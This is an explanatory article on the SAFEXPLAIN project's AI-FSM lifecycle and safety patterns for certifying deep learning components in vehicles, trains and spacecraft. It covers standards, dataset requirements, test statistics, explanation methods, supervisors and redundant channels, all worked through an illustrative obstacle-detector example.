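# SAFEXPLAIN's safety lifecycle and safety patterns for certifying deep learning components

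## Why deep learning is hard to certify, and what SAFEXPLAIN set out to do

SAFEXPLAIN was a European research project on the use of deep learning in cars, trains and spacecraft. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded it from October 2022 to September 2025. In deep learning, engineers collect many examples of inputs with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (a large mathematical function) until its outputs match those answers. Vehicle makers want deep learning because it works very well for recognising objects in camera images, but it is hard to reconcile with the process engineers use to show that a vehicle's electronics are safe. SAFEXPLAIN's main answers to this problem were AI-FSM, a development lifecycle that engineers add to their existing safety process, and a set of safety patterns, which are architectures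 that surround a trained network with checks and conventional fallbacks.

### Functional safety and an obstacle detector

In an obstacle detector that can trigger a vehicle's brakes, a forward-facing camera sends images to a trained neural network. For each person or object it finds, the network outputs a box, a label and a confidence score. Ordinary software then checks whether the object is in the vehicle's path and, if so, triggers the brakes. The deep learning component consists of the network and the software that runs it. This illustrative example is close to the project's railway case study, which, according to AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), uses artificial vision to locate people and obstacles on the track.

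Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It includes automatic braking but not a padded bumper, which protects pedestrians without having to respond to anything. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats the standard definition of a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. For automatic braking, the hazardous event is the vehicle reaching a person in its path, the safe state is standing still, and the safety function is to detect the person and brake in time.

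That function can fail in several ways, and safety engineers treat them differently. A random hardware fault is an unpredictable physical breakdown, such as a memory cell that flips and corrupts one of the network's numbers. Engineers estimate how often these faults happen and add error-correcting memory or a duplicate computer. A systematic fault is a mistake built into the design. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels of the image, every vehicle in the fleet has the same defect, and a duplicate computer running the same code will repeat it. Only changing the design or the way of working removes the fault.

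A system has a functional insufficiency when it can perform inadequately even though its hardware works and its code is correct. For example, a detector can miss a person crouching in deep shadow because its training images included few such people. Schwalbe (2023), in a presentation for the car supplier Continental, accordingly divides automotive safety into the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunction and the absence of unreasonable risk from the intended functionality, including its performance limits and foreseeable misuse.

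For a trained network, the boundary between performance limits and systematic faults is less clear than these definitions suggest. A gap in the training data is a performance limit, but it also fits the definition of a systematic fault because only retraining or redesign will remove it. ISO/IEC's report extends the known measures against systematic failures to AI, and refers readers to the separate automotive standard for performance limits.

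### The standards involved

The main documents are these:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable electronic systems that carry out safety functions, and IEC (2010) also offers it for direct use where a sector has no standard of its own.
- ISO 26262 applies the same approach to malfunctions in the electronics of road vehicles.
- ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers road-vehicle hazards that arise although nothing has broken.
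- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles.
- The EN 5012x family, from the European standards body CENELEC, covers railway systems, their software and their signalling electronics.
- The ECSS standards, from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, govern the engineering and quality assurance of European space projects.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the technical report on AI and functional safety, and it gives guidance without setting requirements that a product could pass or fail.

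The car and rail standards use IEC 61508 as their reference, but the space standards do not, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, including several SAFEXPLAIN members. A method that satisfies an assessor in one field therefore needs some adaptation before it satisfies an assessor in another.

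### Integrity levels, the V-model and the assessor

Work on the detector starts with a hazard analysis, in which the team lists what could go wrong and how bad it would be. A person the detector misses may die, and hard braking for an obstacle that is not there can cause a rear-end collision. Each hazard leads to a safety goal, and each goal receives an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The automotive equivalents run from ASIL A to ASIL D, and teams derive them from how likely the dangerous situation is, how severe the harm would be and how far the people involved could still control the outcome. Space projects use criticality categories.

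Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put the tolerable rate of dangerous failures for the most critical systems at around 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years of operation. Nobody can establish such a rate by test driving. As a rule of thumb, *n* hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would take three billion failure-free hours. The obstacle detector may well have a less strict target, but the same difficulty arises even when the tolerable rate is several orders of magnitude higher. The standards therefore rely heavily on evidence of how engineers designed and checked the system, in addition to evidence of how it performed.

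The V-model organises that evidence. Down the left side of the V, engineers turn the safety goal ("the vehicle shall not hit a person on its path") into system requirements, such as a detection distance and a maximum delay before braking. They divide these among the parts of an architecture, write requirements for each piece of software, and then write the code. Up the right side, each level of design has a matching level of testing. Unit tests check the code against the detailed design, integration tests check the assembled parts against the architecture, system tests check the vehicle against the system requirements, and validation checks the result against the safety goal. Functional safety management (FSM) is the set of plans, documents and reviews used to manage this process.

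An assessor then judges whether the work supports the claim of safety. Assessors must be independent of the developers, and higher integrity levels require more independence. They follow links from a hazard to a goal, from the goal to a requirement, and from the requirement to specific lines of code and the test that exercised them. Engineers call these links traceability. The developers usually present all of this as a safety case, a structured argument that, as Schwalbe describes it, divides claims into sub-claims until each is supported by evidence. Where certification applies, a certification body issues a certificate based on such an assessment.

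### Where a trained network breaks the process

The chain of links becomes hard to continue at the neural network. The team can require the detector to find every person within a given distance, but nobody can specify what a person is in terms of pixels, which is why the team uses deep learning in the first place. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that, as a result, the choice of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) together replace a formal specification. The network will probably learn what the team put into the data, though not always perfectly, and it cannot learn what they left out.

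Without a specification, traceability is lost too. In conventional code, an assessor who asks how the detector handles wheelchair users can expect to find a requirement, a function and a test. With a neural network, the assessor finds only training images and millions of parameters. Most of those parameters contribute to every prediction, so no subset of them can be identified as implementing the wheelchair requirement.

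For the same reason, engineers cannot add safeguards to a network one at a time. In ordinary safety engineering, each hazard has its own countermeasure, and designers try to keep the countermeasures from interfering with each other so that they can verify each separately. Suppose the detector does poorly on people in high-visibility clothing, and the team adds a thousand images of them to the training data. Retraining changes the whole network and may also change its performance on cyclists at dusk, so any earlier test result may no longer hold.

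Testing provides less evidence about deep learning components than about conventional software. A standard measure of how thoroughly conventional software has been tested is the share of its code that the tests execute. But a typical image-recognition network runs nearly the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so testing it on a single photograph can execute almost all the code without showing much about how it will handle the next one. The technical report makes the more general point that the structure of conventional software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, which is not the case for most data-driven AI.

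A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same image gives the same output. But nobody can predict from inspection which images it will get wrong, so its developers describe its performance statistically, for instance as 99% accurate. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that an error rate considered excellent in general AI work is many orders of magnitude too high for the most critical systems. At ten images a second, the detector makes 36,000 predictions an hour, and at 99% accuracy 360 of them would be wrong. Many of those errors would be harmless, and a person missed in one image may be detected in the next, so this is not the rate of dangerous failures. But successive images look alike, so misses tend to come in runs, and a run of misses can be fatal.

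An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If one in a hundred people in the test images uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses 40% of them, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that metrics discard information and can obscure safety problems. It adds that conditions change after training. For example, new kinds of scooter appear on the road, and a detector that passed every test may gradually perform worse even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

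Machine learning engineers use "validation" to mean a check during training that the model is converging, while safety engineers use it to mean the final demonstration that the system meets its safety goals. An assessor may therefore take a team's good validation results as much stronger evidence of safety than they are.

These difficulties leave the assessor without the usual evidence, though they don't make deep learning unsafe by definition. When ISO and IEC published their report in January 2024, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The automotive standard ISO 26262 left a further gap because it allows a part whose malfunction poses little risk to be labelled QM (quality management) and skip detailed safety analysis. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and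 colleagues (2026) argue that such parts can still contribute to SOTIF hazards once they contain AI, and that compliance with ISO/PAS 8800 requires reassessing them. The argument is sound within its scope, because a grade based on the effects of a malfunction is a poor guide to the harm a component can do when it works as built but produces a wrong output.

The technical report describes two general approaches, and SAFEXPLAIN drew on both. Engineers can analyse the trained model until people understand its behaviour, which is usually harder, or they can judge it indirectly by closely controlling the data and the development process.

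### The plan and the partners

Abella, Perez and colleagues (2023) presented the original plan in *Safexplain*, a paper at DATE, a European conference on electronic design. They identified four conflicts between deep learning and functional safety and proposed work on each.

To address the lack of explainability and traceability, SAFEXPLAIN planned deep learning solutions that were traceable end to end and included ways to explain whether a given prediction should be trusted. The project's later progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, gives the example of a dog appearing in front of a system trained to identify only people. A supervisor, which is a check that runs alongside the network, should flag that the input differs from the training data.

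Safety requirements also vary by use. A detector that only warns a driver needs less protection than one that alone determines when to brake. Abella and colleagues therefore proposed a range of increasingly sophisticated safety patterns, matched to how much the system's safety depends on the network.

The other two strands concern the underlying software and hardware. Deep learning libraries, the ready-made code that runs a network, were not written to functional safety rules, so the team planned implementations that would comply. The hardware strand concerns timing, because a correct detection is useless if the vehicle no longer has room to brake. The powerful processors that neural networks need make running times hard to predict. The team intended to configure the hardware to behave as predictably as possible and to use probabilistic timing analysis for the remaining variation.

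Six organisations shared the work. The launch announcement from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center gives their roles:

| Partner | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) | Spain | Coordination; computing platform and timing |
| IKERLAN | Spain | Functional safety; railway case study |
| RISE | Sweden | AI |
| NavInfo | Netherlands | Automotive case study |
| AIKO | Italy | Space case study |
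| exida development | Italy | Functional safety and automotive expertise |

SAFEXPLAIN had a total budget of €3.7 million, according to RISE's *Safe and explainable critical embedded systems based on AI*. Jaume Abella, the coordinator, said at the launch that the project would lay the groundwork for certifying fully autonomous systems of any type, whereas existing examples were specific and did not generalise.

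CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the project's entry in the EU's research database, states that the plan also included a review of the solutions by certification experts at exida and an independent assessment by subcontracted external experts. The external assessment would be stronger evidence because exida was itself a project partner. Even a favourable assessment would be an opinion on methods and demonstrators, whereas certifying the obstacle detector would require a finished product, a stated use and its own safety case.

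## Developing a component under the AI-FSM lifecycle

AI-FSM keeps the conventional V-model and adds a path for the part of the system that engineers train rather than program. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that engineers apply alongside their existing functional safety management, so they still need a hazard analysis, a conventional software process and an assessor.

### Where the lifecycle joins the V-model

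Traditional FSM needs additions once an AI function implements a safety requirement, according to *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, HiPEAC's announcement of a webinar by two IKERLAN engineers. In the obstacle detector, this happens when the team divides the system requirements among the camera, the network, the braking software and the brakes. The network might have to detect people in the vehicle's path within 100 metres, by day or night, in rain but not in dense fog, and miss fewer than one in a thousand. (All figures for the detector are illustrative.) The weather and lighting limits come from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the team intends the system to work.

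CORDIS divides the lifecycle that follows into setting up the training and validation data, training the network, and inference, which means running the trained network on new images during operation. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) had already described a similar order, with data management, model learning and model verification as the stages that produce a trained model. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, splits the work further in its machine learning guidance, with separate steps for implementing the trained model and for verifying the version that will run in service. AI-FSM's contribution is to tie such steps to functional safety management.

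CORDIS gives the order of the work but does not list the documents each phase must produce. The table below applies that order to the obstacle detector. The documents and conditions in the table are examples of what a team could expect from ordinary V-model practice and EASA's steps, not AI-FSM's own checklist.

| Phase | Starts from | Documents | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | The network's safety requirements and the ODD | Dataset requirements, collection and labelling records, dataset verification report | The ODD contains a condition that the team cannot cover with data |
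| Training | Approved datasets with fixed version numbers | Training plan, record of code and settings, model test report | The network misses too many people, or misses one group far more often |
| Inference | The final trained model and the vehicle's processor | Conversion record, comparison with the trained model, timing report | The converted network gives different detections or runs too slowly |
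| Operation | The assessed software version and its ODD | Monitoring plan, incident log, change requests | Road conditions or the vehicle's equipment change |

SAFEXPLAIN published AI-FSM on Zenodo, a repository for research outputs, on 12 April 2024. The record lists version 1.0, but the archive's file name contains "v2.0". A team that cites AI-FSM in its safety plan should therefore record the file name and the checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that an assessor can tell which text the team followed. The licence excludes commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. A train manufacturer would therefore be wise to ask permission before basing its product documentation on the package.

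CORDIS also lists a companion deliverable, *Safety lifecycle considerations*, which made an initial selection of safety techniques and restrictions for specifying, designing, implementing and testing deep learning software. In a later companion document listed there, Fernández, Agirre and colleagues presented the lifecycle at CARS 2024, a workshop on critical automotive applications.

### Data management

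Because the training data partly replaces a specification, the team starts by working out what data each safety requirement needs. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI safety, puts particular emphasis on linking AI safety requirements and their dataset requirements in both directions. For the detector, the requirement to find people at night might lead to a minimum number of images, at each distance, of people lit only by headlights. An assessor can trace that requirement to the images, or start with a group of images and trace them back to the requirement they serve. This restores some of the traceability that engineers lose at the network, because the team can at least point to the examples meant to train it to detect wheelchair users.

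To write dataset requirements, the team needs a systematic list of situations. One source is exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025). In SOTIF, a triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system without a fault, such as a low sun directly behind a pedestrian. The catalogue appeared in September 2025, the project's last month, well after the AI-FSM release.

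Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five distances and six postures already make 360 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to 36,000. Some combinations are rare or dangerous to stage, so teams often fill the gaps with computer-generated images. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process that includes both synthetic and real data. But generated images may lack the noise and glare of a real camera, so good results on synthetic people are weaker evidence than good results on real ones.

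The team then divides the data into training, validation and test sets. It uses the training set to adjust the network's parameters and the validation set, in the machine learning sense, to compare versions during development. It keeps the test set aside until the end. All images from the same recording should go into the same set, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the test partly measures what the network has memorized.

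ISO/PAS 8800's dataset lifecycle also includes a safety analysis to identify insufficiencies in the data that could affect the system's safety and to propose countermeasures. A likely insufficiency for the detector is a labelling error. If an annotator overlooks a person crouching in shadow, training treats that person as background and pushes the network towards ignoring similar people. A second annotator can relabel a sample to estimate how often this happens, and can concentrate on the difficult images.

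The team can move on to training when it has evidence for every dataset requirement. If it cannot get enough images of people in snow, it can instead remove snow from the ODD. Something must then stop the vehicle from relying on the detector when it snows, which adds a requirement elsewhere in the V-model.

### Training

Engineers typically begin this phase by choosing a type of model, as *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* describes. They also choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern training and the model's complexity. Poor choices can lead to overfitting, in which the network fits peculiarities of its training images and does worse on new ones. The team trains several candidates, compares them on the validation set and records the data version, code and settings. This record lets another engineer repeat the training and an assessor check that the tested network came from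 the approved data.

The braking software acts only on detections above a set confidence score. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more needless braking for shadows and plastic bags. The safety team should use the hazard analysis to set the threshold according to the severity of each hazard, and record its reasons. A machine learning engineer might instead pick the threshold with the best average score, which usually treats the two errors as equally bad.

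When the team has chosen a final network, it runs the test set. The number of test cases it needs follows from a short calculation, given here as an illustration and not as a threshold from AI-FSM. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability that the detector gets through *n* independent cases without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants to support a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% should have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

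0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the team needs about 3,000 cases without a single miss. If it decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs about 4,740.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and represent the ODD. At ten images a second, five minutes of video contain 3,000 images, but if they all show the same pedestrian, they amount to roughly one case. It is better to count encounters, each being one approach to one person, and to draw them from different places, days and people. The mix must also match the conditions of use, so a test set recorded in daylight can't support claims about performance at night, however large it is.

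Even a representative set can provide little evidence about a small group. If 1% of the people in 3,000 encounters use wheelchairs, the set contains about 30 of them. If the component misses none of them, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate for wheelchair users is below about 10%, an upper bound a hundred times higher than the overall one. To support the 0.1% target for this group separately, the team would need 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users.

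Suppose the detector misses four people in a test and the team retrains it with similar images. The original test set is no longer a fair sample, because the team has used it to improve the network. The team needs fresh test data and should budget for it before training starts.

Even when a component tests well, the assessor must still judge how carefully the team worked. Kläs, Adler and colleagues, in *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, propose a safety argument with two branches. One claims that the component meets a probabilistic target with a stated level of confidence. The other claims that measures taken during the AI lifecycle have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. The 3,000 encounters would belong in the first branch, and the records that a team keeps under AI-FSM would mostly belong in the second. This division is sensible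 because neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Careful records do not show that the detector detects people, and the assessor cannot rely on a test result without records of where the test cases came from.

### Inference

Engineers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it for the smaller processor in the vehicle. They may store its parameters with fewer digits (quantisation) and merge some of its operations to save time. Each change can alter the output slightly. If the braking software ignores detections with a confidence below 0.50, it will ignore a person whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 during conversion. Results for the trained model therefore do not automatically apply to the deployed one, so EASA has good reason to treat verification of the inference model as a separate step.

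The team would run the same test images through both versions of the detector, running the converted one on the vehicle's processor. It would then examine every encounter in which the versions lead to different braking decisions. Comparing only the overall miss rates is not enough, because the converted network could miss ten people the original detected and detect ten others the original missed, leaving the total unchanged.

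The team also has to measure how long the network takes to process each image. At ten images a second, it has 100 milliseconds per image, during which a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers about 1.7 metres. SAFEXPLAIN worked with the NVIDIA Orin, a processor for vehicles and robots. CORDIS reports that by March 2024 the partners had moved their case studies onto the Orin, identified suitable configurations and laid the basis for real-time guarantees. A product team would still need timing evidence for its own network and software.

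If the converted network gives different detections, the team can go back and convert it with less rounding. If the network is too slow, the team may have to train a smaller one, and the test results from the training phase would then no longer apply. Once the converted network meets its requirements, development returns to the conventional V-model, and engineers test the component with the camera, the braking software and the brakes.

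### Operation

According to CORDIS, the lifecycle includes inference during operation. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly requires continuous monitoring and risk management after deployment, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. SAFEXPLAIN demonstrated some of this monitoring in its small-scale Core Demo. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that, in a simplified case of one spacecraft docking with another, the project's platform monitored for sensor faults and drift, a gradual change away from expected conditions. The demonstration shows that engineers can build such monitoring into the platform, but it provides no evidence from vehicles in service.

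The obstacle detector's false alarms are easy to record because the vehicle brakes. Misses are harder to record because the detector produces nothing to log when it misses a person. To find them, the operator needs another source, such as a second sensor, driver reports or a regular review of recorded video. A supervisor, which checks single predictions at runtime, can also flag unfamiliar images, and the team can then look for patterns across many journeys.

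Suppose this review shows that the detector often misses people on a new type of scooter. The team writes a new dataset requirement, collects images and trains the network again. Because retraining changes the whole network, the team must also repeat the earlier tests and check that the new version still finds everyone the old one found. The team must convert the network again and repeat the comparison on the vehicle's processor.

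Ullrich and colleagues argue that the classical V-model is reaching its limits with systems of this kind, and propose an extension built around iterative, data-based development and continuous integration (frequent merging and testing of changes). AI-FSM stays closer to the V-model, which helps because assessors already know it. The two approaches are compatible if a team treats each retraining as another pass through the lifecycle, but an operator that wants monthly updates would have to automate much of the testing.

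### Explanations as evidence

SAFEXPLAIN's name refers to explainable AI, methods that help people understand why a network gave a certain output. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, the announcement of a webinar by RISE's Robert Lowe, notes a lack of systematic ways to use these methods in the machine learning lifecycle. The project responds with "explainability by design", which builds them into the lifecycle from the start.

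RISE's *EXPLib* is an open-source Python library, with contributions from IKERLAN and AIKO, that collects explanation methods and shows how to use their results in AI-FSM activities. RISE had published no numbered release, so a team that uses the library should record the exact version of the code it ran. RISE warns that the library relies on other open-source projects with their own licences and stability guarantees.

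Three widely used methods give an idea of what such tools do:

- Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a prediction.
- LIME changes or hides parts of an image many times, then fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's output.
- SHAP divides a prediction among the parts of the input by estimating how much each contributes in different combinations.

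*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) matches these methods to phases of a safety lifecycle for British health software. All three support validation, where experts check whether the model's apparent reasoning agrees with clinical knowledge. For risk identification, the framework uses them alongside measurements of explanation stability to find biases and shortcuts. After release, it tracks whether the features the model relies on change over time. *XAIR*, a review of explanation methods, also arranges its material by development phase, from requirements to deployment.

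Most of this applies to the obstacle detector. Explanations are probably most useful just after training, when they can reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. *The Methods and Approaches of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions a model that recognised boats only if there was water in the picture. A railway detector might recognise people only next to a platform edge, because most people in its training images stood on platforms. If a heatmap highlighted the platform edge, the team would return to data management to add images of people elsewhere. Explanations are less useful during conversion, because engineers can directly compare the model's outputs before and after. In operation, a shift in the highlighted regions could be an early sign that conditions have changed.

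The main objection is that an explanation may not reflect what the network computes. LIME's simple model can imitate the network's output around one image while relying on different features. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a worker's body doesn't show whether the network recognised a human shape or merely an orange jacket.

Rizzo, in a doctoral thesis, calls the missing property faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects a model's actual reasoning, and argues that researchers can measure it instead of assuming it. Rizzo's tests are for temporal attention, a mechanism that weights different moments in a sequence, so the detector's team would need its own tests. The team could cover the highlighted region and check whether the detection disappears more often than when they cover a random region of the same size. This test is imperfect because an image with a grey patch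 looks unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may confuse the network.

In AIODP, the project claims only that explanations may help by offering evidence that AI-based sensors are properly trained and work as expected. How much they help depends on what the explanation shows. If a heatmap highlights the platform edge, the team can test the model on photos of people away from platforms and count the misses. That result holds even if the heatmap is unfaithful. If the heatmap highlights the person, as hoped, there is no obvious follow-up test and the team has to trust the explanation method. An assessor should therefore give much more credit for faults that engineers found through explanations and then fixed than for reassuring heatmaps. RISE overstates what EXPLib does when it says the library ensures that models and data comply with AI-FSM and, in turn, with safety standards.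 Compliance depends on the requirements, the data and the tests, and a library can supply only some of the evidence.

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a design in which a neural network proposes where the clear track lies and a separate controller checks the proposal against rules about gauge, parallelism and curvature. Safety depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works inside. Where this approach applies, it gives a stronger safety argument than any heatmap, but it needs rules that engineers can write down. They can write rules for track because rails have a known spacing and limited curvature, but there is no comparable rule for deciding whether a dark shape beside the rails is a person.

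## Choosing a safety pattern for the component

A network that passes every test under AI-FSM will still fail to detect some people. SAFEXPLAIN's safety patterns use the rest of the system to limit the harm the network's errors can do. Engineers should choose a pattern early, while they divide the system requirements among the parts of the vehicle, because the pattern determines how much of the safety target the network has to meet by itself. The choice depends mainly on the usage level, which is how much the system's safety relies on the network's output.

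### Three usage levels

According to CORDIS, a network can provide complementary safety-related information, intervene in managing safety, or implement the safety function itself. CORDIS calls these roles integrity levels, but unlike SILs and ASILs, they describe the network's part in controlling a hazard.

The project defined its patterns in the deliverable *DL safety architectural patterns and platform*. CORDIS summarises it as an analysis of recurring safety problems, with a set of patterns tailored to the project's computing platform. The three arrangements below are illustrations that apply the project's building blocks to the obstacle detector, and they are not designs from the deliverable.

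Suppose first that a radar and conventional software decide when to brake, and the network provides only complementary information by giving the driver an earlier warning. Camera images pass through an input check to the network, and its output passes through a supervisor to a warning light. The radar signal reaches the brakes by a separate route. If a check fails, the system switches off the warning and tells the driver, and the radar keeps working as before. The assessor's main concern is interference. If the network uses memory or computing time that the radar software needs, it can delay braking even though it sends no signal to the brakes. The team should also find out how drivers use the warning, because if they stop watching the road, safety depends on the network more than the design assumed.

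At the intervention level, the network can trigger the brakes, but so can other parts of the system. SAFEXPLAIN built its Core Demo around this case. insideHPC describes the demo as a skeleton of replaceable blocks for inference, supervision and diagnostics, in which AI influences decisions but does not solely determine them. insideHPC also names assisted braking as the intended automotive use. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls the demo's automotive, rail and space scenarios toy examples, so they illustrate the architecture but do not measure its safety.

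For the obstacle detector, a decision block would receive the radar signal and any network detection that the supervisor accepts. It would brake if either indicated an obstacle, and the network could never cancel braking triggered by the radar. If a check failed, the decision block would ignore the network and slow the vehicle to a speed that the radar could support. Suppose the network detects people up to 100 metres away and the radar only up to 40, and the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second reaction time. It can then stop within 100 metres from about 105 km/h, but within 40 metres only from about 63 km/h. Slowing from 105 to 63 km/h takes about 54 metres. The last accepted image showed 100 metres of clear road, so the vehicle has room to slow down unless someone steps into its path in the meantime.

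When no conventional sensor can find people well enough, the network has to implement the safety function. The pattern then needs at least two detection channels, each with its own input check and supervisor, and a voter that compares their results. If one channel fails a check, the vehicle can continue slowly on the other for a limited time. If both fail, simple conventional software brings the vehicle to a stop. This fallback does not need to recognise people, but the team has to show that stopping is safe wherever it may happen, including in tunnels and on level crossings.

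A team should pick the lowest usage level that still gives the vehicle the function it needs. Moving the network from providing complementary information to performing the safety function requires a second channel, a voter and a much harder argument about the network's errors, so buying a better radar often costs less.

### Checks on the input, the prediction and the platform

Diagnostics check the camera and its connection for faults before the network processes an image. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty road, the network will keep correctly reporting an empty road, so its output won't reveal the fault. A counter in each image reveals it immediately. Other simple checks can detect a covered lens or an almost entirely black image. Engineers can write and test these checks as conventional software.

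Supervisors handle images that arrive intact but may still lead to a wrong prediction. CORDIS lists three reasons to distrust a prediction: the input may differ from the training data, the model may be unreliable even on familiar input, or the image may contain too little information, as when objects overlap. The fix depends on the reason, since more training images can help with an unfamiliar scooter but cannot reveal a person completely hidden behind a parked van.

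SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released tools for these checks in DLLib, a software library for image-based deep learning. One tool uses variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the detector's training images rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the image is unlike the training data. DLLib applies this method to the detector's inputs, outputs and intermediate values. It can also run altered copies of an image through the detector, where widely varying results suggest uncertainty. Another component, the surrogate model, is a lightweight alternative to the main detector that works from selected features.

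A supervisor can also be wrong, and at ten images a second, wrongly flagging 0.1% of images means 36 false alarms an hour. The team could require three flags in a row, but at 60 km/h the vehicle would travel another 3.3 metres before the response. An autoencoder may also rebuild some unfamiliar images well and so fail to flag them. The autoencoder is a trained network, so the team needs data requirements and test results for it, as it does for the detector.

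Aldomà, Brando and colleagues measured what a system gains when it can withhold a prediction in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. They arranged three small networks in a row to classify German road signs. Before each network, another network called a meta-classifier estimated whether the next prediction would be right. If the estimate was above 0.9, the system used the prediction. Otherwise it passed the image to a network trained specifically on the images rejected so far. Images that all three meta-classifiers rejected went to an outside safety measure, such as slowing down.

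| Result on 12,630 test images | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three networks, rejection allowed | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three networks, always answering | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from rejecting images. When the system had to answer every time, the extra networks raised accuracy by less than five percentage points. The rejections were mostly justified, since the third network would have misclassified about 88% of the rejected images. But 11% of the system's answers were still wrong, and a vehicle that slowed down for more than a quarter of all road signs would be unusable. Aldomà and colleagues note that the scheme also works with more accurate networks, which should reject fewer images. A product team would need to know how many fewer.

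The last group of checks concerns the platform, meaning the processor and the software services that run on it. SAFEXPLAIN's middleware sits between the applications and the NVIDIA Orin processor. It provides these services and controls the applications. In the obstacle detector, a timer would check that a result arrives every 100 milliseconds. If a result came late, the decision block should treat it as missing and not reuse the previous one, because an old "clear road" message looks the same as a new one.

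### Redundant channels that need not match exactly

Safety engineers have long used dual and triple modular redundancy (DMR and TMR). In DMR, two channels do the same calculation. A mismatch reveals a fault but not which channel has it, so the system usually goes to a safe state. TMR adds a third channel, so if one channel is faulty, the system can use the majority result and continue.

The channels should also differ in some way. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* explains that both copies often run on one graphics processor for efficiency, where a single fault could cause the same error in both and the comparison would miss it. These processors lack explicit hardware features for keeping the copies different, so engineers have to create the difference in software.

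Conventional redundancy requires the channels' results to match bit for bit, which rules out most ways of making the channels differ. Caro, Brando and Abella (2024), in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, observe that object detection does not need exact agreement. If one channel reports a person with 81% confidence and the other reports the same person two pixels to the left with 79%, both are right for the purpose of braking. Caro et al. therefore compare the meaning of the results. In the obstacle detector, two detections could count as a match if they have the same label, both exceed the confidence threshold, and their boxes overlap enough.

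Because of this tolerance, each channel can receive a slightly different image. Caro, Brando and Abella, for example, add a little random noise, which changes almost every number in the calculation but not whether the picture contains a person. A hardware fault is then unlikely to produce the same wrong detection in both channels. The noise may also expose an uncertain prediction, because the network may miss a person in one version whom it barely detects in the other. The method needs no special hardware. BSC's *Safexplain DIVRED* offers the image-transformation tool under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use, and DLLib includes a related component, SEMDRLIB. The same three researchers developed the design further in a 2025 article in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*.

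The voting rule determines which errors the extra channels reduce. Suppose each channel independently misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, the pair misses only 0.01% of people but brakes needlessly in about 2% of empty scenes. If two of three channels must agree, both rates are about 0.03%. As with the confidence threshold, the choice of voting rule should depend on the hazard analysis.

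### When both channels miss the same person

All of those figures assume that the channels fail independently, but networks with similar training data have similar gaps. If neither was trained on enough examples of people crouching in shadow, both will tend to miss the same person.

Suppose each channel misses 1% of people, and 10% of those misses have a common cause that affects both channels. Both channels then miss 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of people for that shared reason. Each channel also misses 0.9% of people for its own reasons, and these misses coincide for 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of people. The pair therefore misses about 0.11% of people, eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give. A third channel hardly helps, even if any one of the three can trigger the brakes, because a cause that affects all three still leaves a miss rate of 0.1%.

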